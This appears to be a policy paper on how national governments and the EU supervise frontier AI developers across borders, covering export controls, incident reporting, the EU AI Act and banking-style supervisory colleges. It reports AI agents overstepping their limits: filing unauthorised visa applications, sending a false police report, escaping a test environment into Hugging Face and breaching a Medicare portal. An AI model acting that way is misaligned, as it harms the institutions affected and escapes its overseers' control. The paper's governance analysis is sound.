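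The procedure was also in dispute. Members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful.

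The dispute hardly mattered to foreign users at the time, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening despite disagreeing with it. A weak legal basis for such an order protects people abroad only if the developer is willing to risk prosecution or a court acts within days.

### Requests, contracts and the White House Accord

Governments can also ask developers to limit a release without ordering them to. On 26 June, a second developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them only to a small group of partners. According to Mayer Brown, it gave officials the partners' names and called the arrangement a "short-term step". The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Axios reported that OpenAI considered such government reviews unsustainable.

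No law required OpenAI to agree, but refusing would have carried some risk, because another company had received a letter threatening criminal penalties two weeks earlier. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that voluntary frameworks may in practice need tools with "real coercive weight". For users abroad, an informal request can have much the same effect as an order but is harder to contest. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge and no licence to apply for, whereas Legion LegalTech could sue over a licence requirement.

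In procurement, the government can refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts its terms, though the developer can decline and lose the sale. HSF Kramer describes a continuing court battle in which Anthropic is resisting the Department of War's use of its models for "all lawful purposes", which could include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The Department of War wanted fewer restrictions, whereas the Commerce Department wanted more. When a government is both a large customer and a supervisor, its departments may therefore disagree about how cautious a developer should be. Contract terms need not change the product that foreign customers receive, but military use may affect foreigners, and a limit on *domestic* surveillance does not protect them.

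President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits the companies to more than any single contract does. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but the commitments are voluntary. Better internal controls would help users in every country, since a developer usually trains one model for all of them. But the accord gives neither the US government nor anyone abroad a legal remedy if a company neglects its controls.

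### The October demand for incident reports

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first test came within days and concerned incidents that Anthropic had discovered in late September and reported to the authorities. Anthropic's AI agents had used government websites and other public services without permission. One test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public State Department form in August and another in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The State Department processed none of the applications, and its systems were not breached. An agent had also sent a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 reports in *Incydent z AI*.

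The White House responded on 9 October with what *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) calls a mandate. The Force stated that every company developing AI must report security breaches immediately and repair the damage, and that this was not optional. It also expected companies to inform the affected institutions, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and compensate those harmed.

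It is doubtful that this created a new legal duty. The statement specified no penalties, and UA.News found no description of how officials would check compliance. On 17 October, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the Force was considering, according to MeriTalk. The Force has 120 days from its creation to make recommendations, which takes it to the start of February 2027. Until a law or regulation follows, the October statement is best understood as a strong demand from a government that has other ways of making life difficult for developers. (At state level, California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office.)

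The demand could still help foreign victims. If an agent had filed false applications with Brazil's foreign ministry, the ministry would be an affected institution, so the developer should tell it. But the accounts of the statement mention no channel for passing reports to other governments. If the developer failed to tell Brazil, Brazilian officials would have to rely on Washington knowing about the incident and choosing to tell them.

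### How China controls its own developers

China relies more on rules written in advance. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Article 19 lets officials inspect providers and requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms. CAISI lacks supervisory powers of this kind.

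The Measures are of limited use to people abroad, however. Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers. They also include rules on political content, such as a duty to uphold "core socialist values", which a foreign government may not consider a safety matter.

China can restrict exports too. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the Chinese government began requiring an export licence for personalised recommendation technology. But many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which the government could not withdraw the way the United States withdrew Fable 5.

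### What other countries gain and lose by relying on the home state

The home state can give itself access to a developer's staff, parameters and trade secrets, which other governments usually lack. In the case of Fable 5, this access let American officials test the old and new safeguards while Anthropic's engineers were working on the repair. The UK AI Security Institute had also tested the safeguards before launch, but it could not have ordered Anthropic to withdraw the model.

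The home state can also act quickly, and it is clear who is responsible for the decision. When Fortis was failing, three governments had to agree on what to do, whereas in June 2026 a single department wrote to one company and the models were off within hours. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, that speed could have protected people in many countries. Anthropic agrees in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

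The administration acted quickly in June partly because it held no interagency review and gave the company no detailed written reasons. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable" instrument available to the administration. A statute could require written reasons and a quick review after an emergency order without delaying the order itself.

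The home state may give little weight to foreigners' interests, and this problem is harder to fix. Axios reports that the June shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies, who had no say in it. In the earlier example of a cut-off, the home state gained 20 and lost 18. The actual order harmed the United States more than the example assumes, because Anthropic could not tell who was a foreigner, so Americans lost access too. If Americans' losses raised the home state's total loss in the example from 18 to 40, the cut-off would no longer be worthwhile for it.

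This gave foreign users some accidental protection, since American customers also wanted the models back. That protection may not last. The exemption of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to selected American organisations first, which reduced the disruption at home and left most foreign users waiting. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, the home state could cut off only foreigners, and would have less reason to restore their access quickly. Many companies already have a reason to work on nationality checks. National Law Review warns customers that they may need to keep foreign employees away from a controlled model, including when an internal tool automatically sends requests to the model.

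The home government's policy can also change faster than other countries can plan. President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters recounts. In May 2025 his administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of model parameters, saying it had stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed an export control that applied even to people who used a model over the internet, and lifted it within three weeks. Each decision may have been defensible by itself, but a health ministry choosing an AI system to use for ten years cannot predict which policy will apply.

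Foreign customers can protect themselves against losing access to a model by keeping a second one ready, preferably one with a different home country from the first or an open-weight model on their own servers. A second model does not help if the first is unsafe and its home government declines to act. The customers' own government then has to use whatever power it has over its market.

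## What other countries can do through control of their own markets

A host state has power over a foreign developer mainly through its right to decide who may sell in its market. It can require the developer to appoint a local representative, answer officials' questions and meet safety duties. If the developer breaks those conditions, the host state can fine it or take the model off the market. The EU's AI Act is the most developed example.

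### How EU law reaches a developer abroad

According to the European Commission, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to every provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Before doing so, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Under Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years, cooperates with officials and can receive their demands in the provider's place. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. Officials can therefore deal with a representative who is subject to EU law, though it may know little beyond what the provider tells it.

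All providers must document their models, explain their abilities and limits to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. Their providers must test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's help page for the Act, they must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. This gives the EU some warning before the model reaches its market.

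These duties began in August 2025, with extra time for models already on sale. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical talks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had four formal powers that it can use if the talks are not enough.

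The European Commission can first request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying with the EU AI Act. *Article 91* of the Act requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

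Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. That condition does not apply to a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A developer can also offer its own remedies, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

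The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing one of these measures, even though the Act calls them "requests". The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond to the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

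Bank supervisors have similar escalating powers, but they can also act on what a bank does internally. Most of the Commission's powers over a foreign developer depend on the developer having a model on the European market. None of the four articles lets the Commission directly stop a training run in California.

### What the Commission did between August and November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies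 that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which left some doubt about whether they were binding. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request for certain AI systems, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Under Article 91, however, a model provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Nobody has tested this, because every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

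Most of the Commission's later questions concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

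By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the EU AI Act and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November it was still gathering information, according to Uuk.

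In its first four months, the Commission publicly used only its mildest powers. That is normal for a supervisor, and a hasty fine might not have survived in court. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that she still lacked a full picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the companies had reported some incidents, but the Commission had learned of others from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. When they don't, the Commission can't find out by requesting information from them.

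Checking the answers is also difficult. Three civil society groups complain in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those about how much computing power a developer used. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

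The Act may not cover the incidents that prompted the questions. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore doubt the Act applies to accidents during internal tests. Hardwareluxx reports that one Commission official thinks it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. That reading is reasonable, since an agent that has escaped onto the internet is no longer only in a laboratory. But if the Act applies only because the model escaped, the Commission would gain authority over the test only after it had gone wrong.

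### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia had no law requiring developers to report such incidents when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). The agent had been given the task of researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

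OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, and the public heard on 24 September.

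About twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for roughly the first eight, so a duty to report known incidents would not have helped during that time, but it could have removed most of the four-week delay that followed. The Australian government was largely responsible for the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting law would shorten that delay only if it named an office to receive the reports and pass them on.

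Australian officials could not see the test or the records of what the agent had done. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Conditions on market entry would not have prevented the breach, because the agent ran on an internal model that OpenAI was not selling. It could have happened even if OpenAI had no customers in Australia.

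Parliament also had trouble questioning the person it wanted. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that a Senate inquiry sent written requests to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing on 6 October and sent Kwon, who apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI also had some control over when the breach became public. A Services Australia official wrote in a text message that he would ask the company to agree not to publicise it unless both sides consented.

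Public pressure had some effect. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting. The government is considering such a rule, plans an AI safety law for 2027 and is examining whether the Medicare breach broke existing law.

The Commission heard about the summer's first incidents sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it before those incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Act's reporting duties may explain the difference, but these incidents were larger and the companies were about to announce them anyway. The comparison is only weak evidence that a reporting law works.

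### When a developer would rather leave

A foreign developer can comply with a host state's demand, stay and refuse, or leave the market. If only money matters, it complies when the yearly cost of complying is less than both its yearly profit in that market and the expected fine for refusing, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and earns €1 billion of profit a year in the EU. The largest possible fine is then €600 million. If meeting a safety demand costs €400 million, the developer can expect to save money by complying only if it thinks the chance of the full fine is above two-thirds. The threat of forced withdrawal from the EU market is stronger, because the developer would lose the whole €1 billion a year.

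If a small country where the developer earns €20 million a year made the same demand, the developer would leave, because an extra round of testing costs the same however small the country is. Copying the EU's 3% fine into national law would not change this. The fine could far exceed the developer's local profit, but a developer with no local assets can stop selling there, and the fine could be hard to collect.

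Developers have delayed or withheld products before. Google opened its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but did not launch it in the EU until July, after discussions with the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold from the EU its new models that handle images as well as text, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Privacy rules were a major issue in both cases, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how developers would react to safety rules.

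Ordering a model off the market also hurts the country that does it. If its hospitals and banks have built their systems around the model, the order disrupts them immediately, and a developer that knows this may doubt that the government will ever issue it. Smaller governments have other reasons for caution. Australia wants American AI companies to invest there, according to The Straits Times, and experts told Khaleej Times that tougher AI laws could add to tensions with Washington.

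### When governments make conflicting demands

A developer can often comply with different national rules by offering different versions of its service, such as one that blocks a topic in one country and another that allows it elsewhere. This does not work when two governments give opposite orders about the same act. If the Commission had requested access to Fable 5 during the June export controls, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let a European evaluator use it. Without one, Anthropic could have faced penalties in Europe for refusing access or in the United States for granting it.

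National rules can also conflict in less dramatic ways. One government might require developers to keep long records of what their agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident, while another requires them to delete personal data quickly. A large developer can hire lawyers to work out how to comply with both, but a smaller one may leave the less valuable market.

### Ring-fencing and local hosting

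Ring-fencing means that a host state requires a foreign company to keep resources or operations inside the state's borders and under the state's control. In banking, this usually means a separate local subsidiary with its own capital and cash, like those New Zealand requires. If the parent gets into trouble abroad, the host supervisor can stop it from taking the subsidiary's money. The drawback is that the group can't easily move that money to another country where it may be needed more.

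A host state could require AI developers to serve local users from local data centres, keep records of use there and employ local staff who can shut the service down. Officials could then inspect the records and stop the service without asking anyone abroad. A stricter rule would require developers to give a local operator a working copy of the model, which the operator could keep running if the developer's home state cut off foreign users.

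A local copy of a foreign model could keep a hospital's software running for a while after the developer withdrew its service. But the developer might also stop supplying security fixes and safeguard updates, and the copy would become outdated. The developer's home state could also forbid it to send the model's parameters abroad. Running a leading model for a whole country requires a large number of advanced chips, which many governments could not afford to keep in reserve.

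Local copies can even make everyone less safe, because each one gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Ring-fencing also would not have stopped the Medicare breach, because the agent reached the portal over the internet.

### Open-weight models

Market controls act on the company that provides a service, so they are less effective when people can use its model without the company. The Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025 the authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's parameters, so Italians could still download them and run the model themselves.

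The AI Act applies to developers that publish their models. An open licence exempts them from some duties, including appointing a representative, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can therefore question the publisher, test the model and impose a fine. A recall would achieve much less, because the publisher cannot delete other people's copies. It also cannot monitor how people use the model on their own computers or fix faults in copies whose owners don't install updates.

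A country where an open-weight model is available can still regulate local cloud companies and the businesses that use the model. This may keep a dangerous model out of hospitals and banks, which obey the law and which regulators monitor, but it will not stop a criminal with suitable hardware from running it. However, no foreign government can switch off an open-weight model, so a country that fears suddenly losing access to AI may welcome such models even though it finds them the hardest to supervise.

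### Whether one large market can set the rules for everyone

Despite these limits, a single large market may be enough to influence what companies do worldwide. If companies cannot afford to leave the EU, and running one product worldwide is cheaper than running two, they will follow EU rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

This should work best for safety measures that are part of the model itself. A developer that tests a model for Europe and repairs a dangerous fault has no reason to sell the faulty version in Kenya. Even one country can sometimes bring about wider changes. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. To get the service restored, OpenAI added privacy measures, including a form that let people across Europe object to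 its use of their data for training.

Data protection law shows that companies may or may not extend one market's rules to the rest of the world. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which placed them outside the regulation. AI developers can make the same choice about any protection they can apply country by country, such as a filter on the model's answers or a delay before release.

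The events of 2026 suggest the effect is limited for AI safety. When the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the Act's duties had applied for almost a year, though the Commission could not yet enforce them. The EU also doesn't seem to think its own market is enough. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU is renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, having so far failed to persuade President Trump.

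Other countries benefit from the EU's work only when it changes what a developer does everywhere. They do not automatically learn what the Commission finds out. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. The Commission is now asking for a full account of the incidents that affected Europe, but Article 91 gives Australia no right to see it.

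## How national supervisors can share information and testing

Australian officials could learn what the European Commission finds if the two agreed to share it. Bank supervisors began making such agreements in the 1970s, after a German bank's failure caused losses across the Atlantic.

### Herstatt, the Basel Concordat and BCCI

Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, lost heavily on currency trades. The German authorities withdrew its licence on 26 June 1974, at the end of the working day, when it was still morning in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in marks that day and were waiting for dollars in exchange. The New York bank that handled Herstatt's dollar payments then stopped making them, so those banks received nothing. Late that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of large industrial economies, set up the Basel Committee.

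In 1975 the committee agreed on the Concordat, a set of principles that divided the supervision of banks' foreign offices between home and host states. The host supervisor was mainly responsible for liquidity, meaning whether a foreign office had enough cash to pay its debts on time. For solvency, meaning whether the office's assets exceeded its debts, the home supervisor was responsible for branches and the host supervisor was mainly responsible for subsidiaries. The Concordat had no legal force. A 1983 revision asked home supervisors to examine each banking group as a whole.

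The structure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) made this very difficult. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked mostly in London. It had offices in about 70 countries, and for years different accounting firms audited the two main banks. In the late 1980s supervisors from several countries formed a group to exchange information about BCCI, but none of them was responsible for the whole company. Supervisors closed BCCI in July 1991, after auditors reported massive fraud to the Bank of England.

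The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards. Every international bank should have a home supervisor able to oversee the whole group, and both the home and host supervisors should consent before the bank opens a foreign office. A host supervisor that thinks the home supervision is inadequate can restrict the bank or keep it out.

Most frontier developers have a clearer home state than BCCI did, but the United States has not made any official responsible for supervising a whole AI company. Other governments could therefore exchange information about an American developer for years and, like BCCI's supervisors, still lack a full picture of it.

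### What a supervisory college does

A supervisory college is a standing group of the national authorities that supervise one multinational firm, normally led by the home supervisor. BCCI's college was an early and unsuccessful example. Colleges became standard for large banks after the 2008 crisis, when the G20 governments called for every major cross-border financial firm to have one.

The home supervisor usually invites supervisors from countries where the bank does a lot of business or where its local office is important to the economy. Many colleges have a small core group for sensitive matters and a larger group for general information. Members exchange risk assessments, inspection plans and figures on capital and cash, and sometimes inspect the bank together. The largest banks also have crisis management groups, which bring in central banks, finance ministries and the authorities that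 wind down failed banks.

A college does not usually take binding decisions. Each member keeps its legal powers and answers to its own government. In the EU, however, members must seek a joint decision on how much capital a bank needs. If they cannot agree within four months, the home supervisor decides for the group and the host supervisors decide for the subsidiaries. A member can also take the dispute to the European Banking Authority, whose decision is binding.

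Members have good reasons to share less when a bank is in trouble. Suppose the home supervisor is quietly arranging the sale of a failing bank and thinks it has a 70% chance of success. If it warns five host supervisors, each has a 10% chance of freezing the bank's local assets to protect its own depositors, and a single freeze would ruin the sale. The chance that no host freezes assets is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the warning reduces the chance of a sale to about 41%. With ten hosts, it would be about 24%. This tempts the home supervisor to stay silent. The hosts know this, so they may freeze assets as soon as they hear a rumour.

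Leaks, secrecy laws and the fear of blame at home add to the temptation to withhold warnings. A college can reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance when members must warn each other and how they may use the warnings, but no member can be sure that the others will keep to the agreement.

### Proposals for AI models and online platforms

In *From principles to practice*, Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025) of Italy's central bank argue for coordinated supervision of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They think a comprehensive international agreement on AI is unlikely soon because the United States, China and the EU have different priorities. They therefore look to bodies that already enforce the law, including financial supervisors, competition agencies and data protection authorities.

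Supervisors in different industries encounter the same few models, and mastering them alone would be impractical for each agency. Companies have more expertise, computing power and data than the agencies. Borgogno and Perrazzelli warn that companies may take bigger risks if they believe supervisors cannot follow what they are doing. They want agencies to pool their knowledge and prepare plans to coordinate immediately in a crisis, since an AI failure may spread faster than earlier market disruptions.

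Two of their main examples are the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and its Canadian counterpart. Each brings together regulators from one country, so they have little reason to suspect one another of protecting a national company. The examples support the idea that agencies with different specialities can help each other, but they are weaker evidence that a home state will share bad news with host states.

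Bennett (2026), in *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators Avoid the Next Grok Scandal*, urges online safety regulators in different countries to copy the Basel Committee after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. He argues that they could agree on when and how companies should assess risks, how to judge the assessments, and when to demand changes, even though countries will probably never agree on which content is harmful or illegal. A company would then have less work to do for other regulators once it had satisfied one, and more to fear from them if it defied one.

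Bennett doesn't think common expectations are enough. During the Grok scandal, regulators apparently shared no confidential information about xAI, even though many of them oversaw it. He wants them to exchange such information and coordinate enforcement, which is closer to what a college does than to what the Basel Committee does.

Confidentiality laws make it harder for supervisors to share information, but he points out that data protection and competition regulators have found ways to do so despite them. In merger cases, competition agencies often ask the companies for a waiver to let them discuss confidential documents with each other. The companies have a reason to sign because they usually want a quick approval. An AI developer might sign a similar waiver to speed up a release, but it would have much less reason to sign one after its AI agents had broken into a government website.

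### Choosing members and giving them access

CAISI, the US testing centre, would be the natural chair of a supervisory college for OpenAI or Anthropic. It signed agreements with both companies in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it has since renegotiated them. But unlike a bank supervisor, CAISI has no power to order changes. The Commerce Department officials who imposed the June export controls would probably need to attend as well.

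Sales would be a poor basis for choosing the other members, since the Medicare breach did not depend on OpenAI having Australian customers. A better arrangement would be a small core of governments with skilled testers and secure facilities, plus a larger group open to any country that wants incident warnings. The UK AI Security Institute would be an obvious core member, with an annual budget of about £66 million according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. The EU's AI Office would complement it, because it has legal powers that the British lack but fewer AI safety staff than it needs to check developers' answers.

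Core members can test a model without having a copy of it. The developer can keep the parameters on its own servers and let approved testers send questions from a secure site, both to the model and to a version with fewer safeguards. This reduces the risk of theft, but the testers depend on the developer to give them the right version. The developer also controls the servers, so it may be able to see what the testers are testing.

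Test results need protection too, because a report on a model's hacking ability may describe software flaws that nobody has fixed. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking such a report in a year, a core of five has about a 10% chance of at least one leak, while a group of 30 has about a 45% chance. The larger group should therefore receive warnings and advice on repairs, but not instructions that an attacker could use.

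Some governments already have suitable channels. Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership in October 2026 and plan to use the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States, for sensitive reports. According to their statement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, they will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Five Eyes leave out France, Japan and almost every poorer country. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

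### Reporting incidents in the same way

A common incident form would let members compare reports from different developers and notice when the same fault appears in several countries. It should identify the model, the systems it reached, the countries affected and whether the incident is continuing. It should also give the dates when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told the victim. In the Medicare case, those dates would have separated OpenAI's delay in discovering the breach from its delay in reporting it.

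Near misses belong on the form as well, because an agent that almost escapes from a test may reveal the same weakness as one that does. Britain plans to cover serious incidents and near misses in amendments to its cybersecurity bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Developers will report near misses more willingly if members agree not to use them as the sole basis for a fine.

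The form also needs a recipient. Each member could name one office that takes reports day and night, which would have spared Australia the day and a half when OpenAI's email went unread. The home supervisor would have to forward any report to the affected countries within a fixed time. Such a rule would fill a gap in the White House's October demand, which created no known channel to foreign governments. (Washington and Beijing announced a separate channel for AI incidents in September.)

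### What the institutes have tested together

Government testing bodies already belong to an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China is not a member.

In their first joint exercise, in 2024, members tested the general knowledge of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, along with its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a text. In the next exercise, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found that the models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Few national institutes could have done this well alone, since it required native speakers to translate the questions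 and check the answers.

Another exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they give it different tools or more attempts. Members can avoid some of these differences by using the same software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing program.

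These exercises were mainly about methods, and they relied heavily on models that anyone could download. No developer had to give ten governments access to an unreleased model. The American and British institutes came closer to that in late 2024, when they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Two friendly governments and willing companies could do this without a formal college, but other countries got no access.

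Joint tests can change what a home state does, even if nobody pays it. In the earlier example of costly testing, the home state did nothing because its share of the benefit, 30, was less than its cost of 40. If joint tests convinced it that the total benefit was 140 rather than 100, its share would rise to 42 and it would act. If it already knew the correct total, more information would make no difference.

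### When members disagree

Officials who accept the same test results may still disagree about whether to allow a release. The British institute told its prime minister in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

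The EU's rule for colleges of bank supervisors could be adapted for AI. Members of an AI college would have a fixed time to try to agree. If they failed, the home state would decide about training and internal use, and each host state would decide about its own market. The home supervisor would have to answer the others' objections in writing.

This division would not work for an open-weight release. Even if cautious members banned it locally, the most permissive member would in effect have decided for everyone. A college could ask developers to delay such releases until the core members finish testing, but without a binding agreement, the developer and its home state could refuse.

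### The dispute over Britain's access

Britain used to have better access to new American models than most host states. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested it. Politico surveyed eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On 16 June a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

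Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access. OpenAI, by contrast, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

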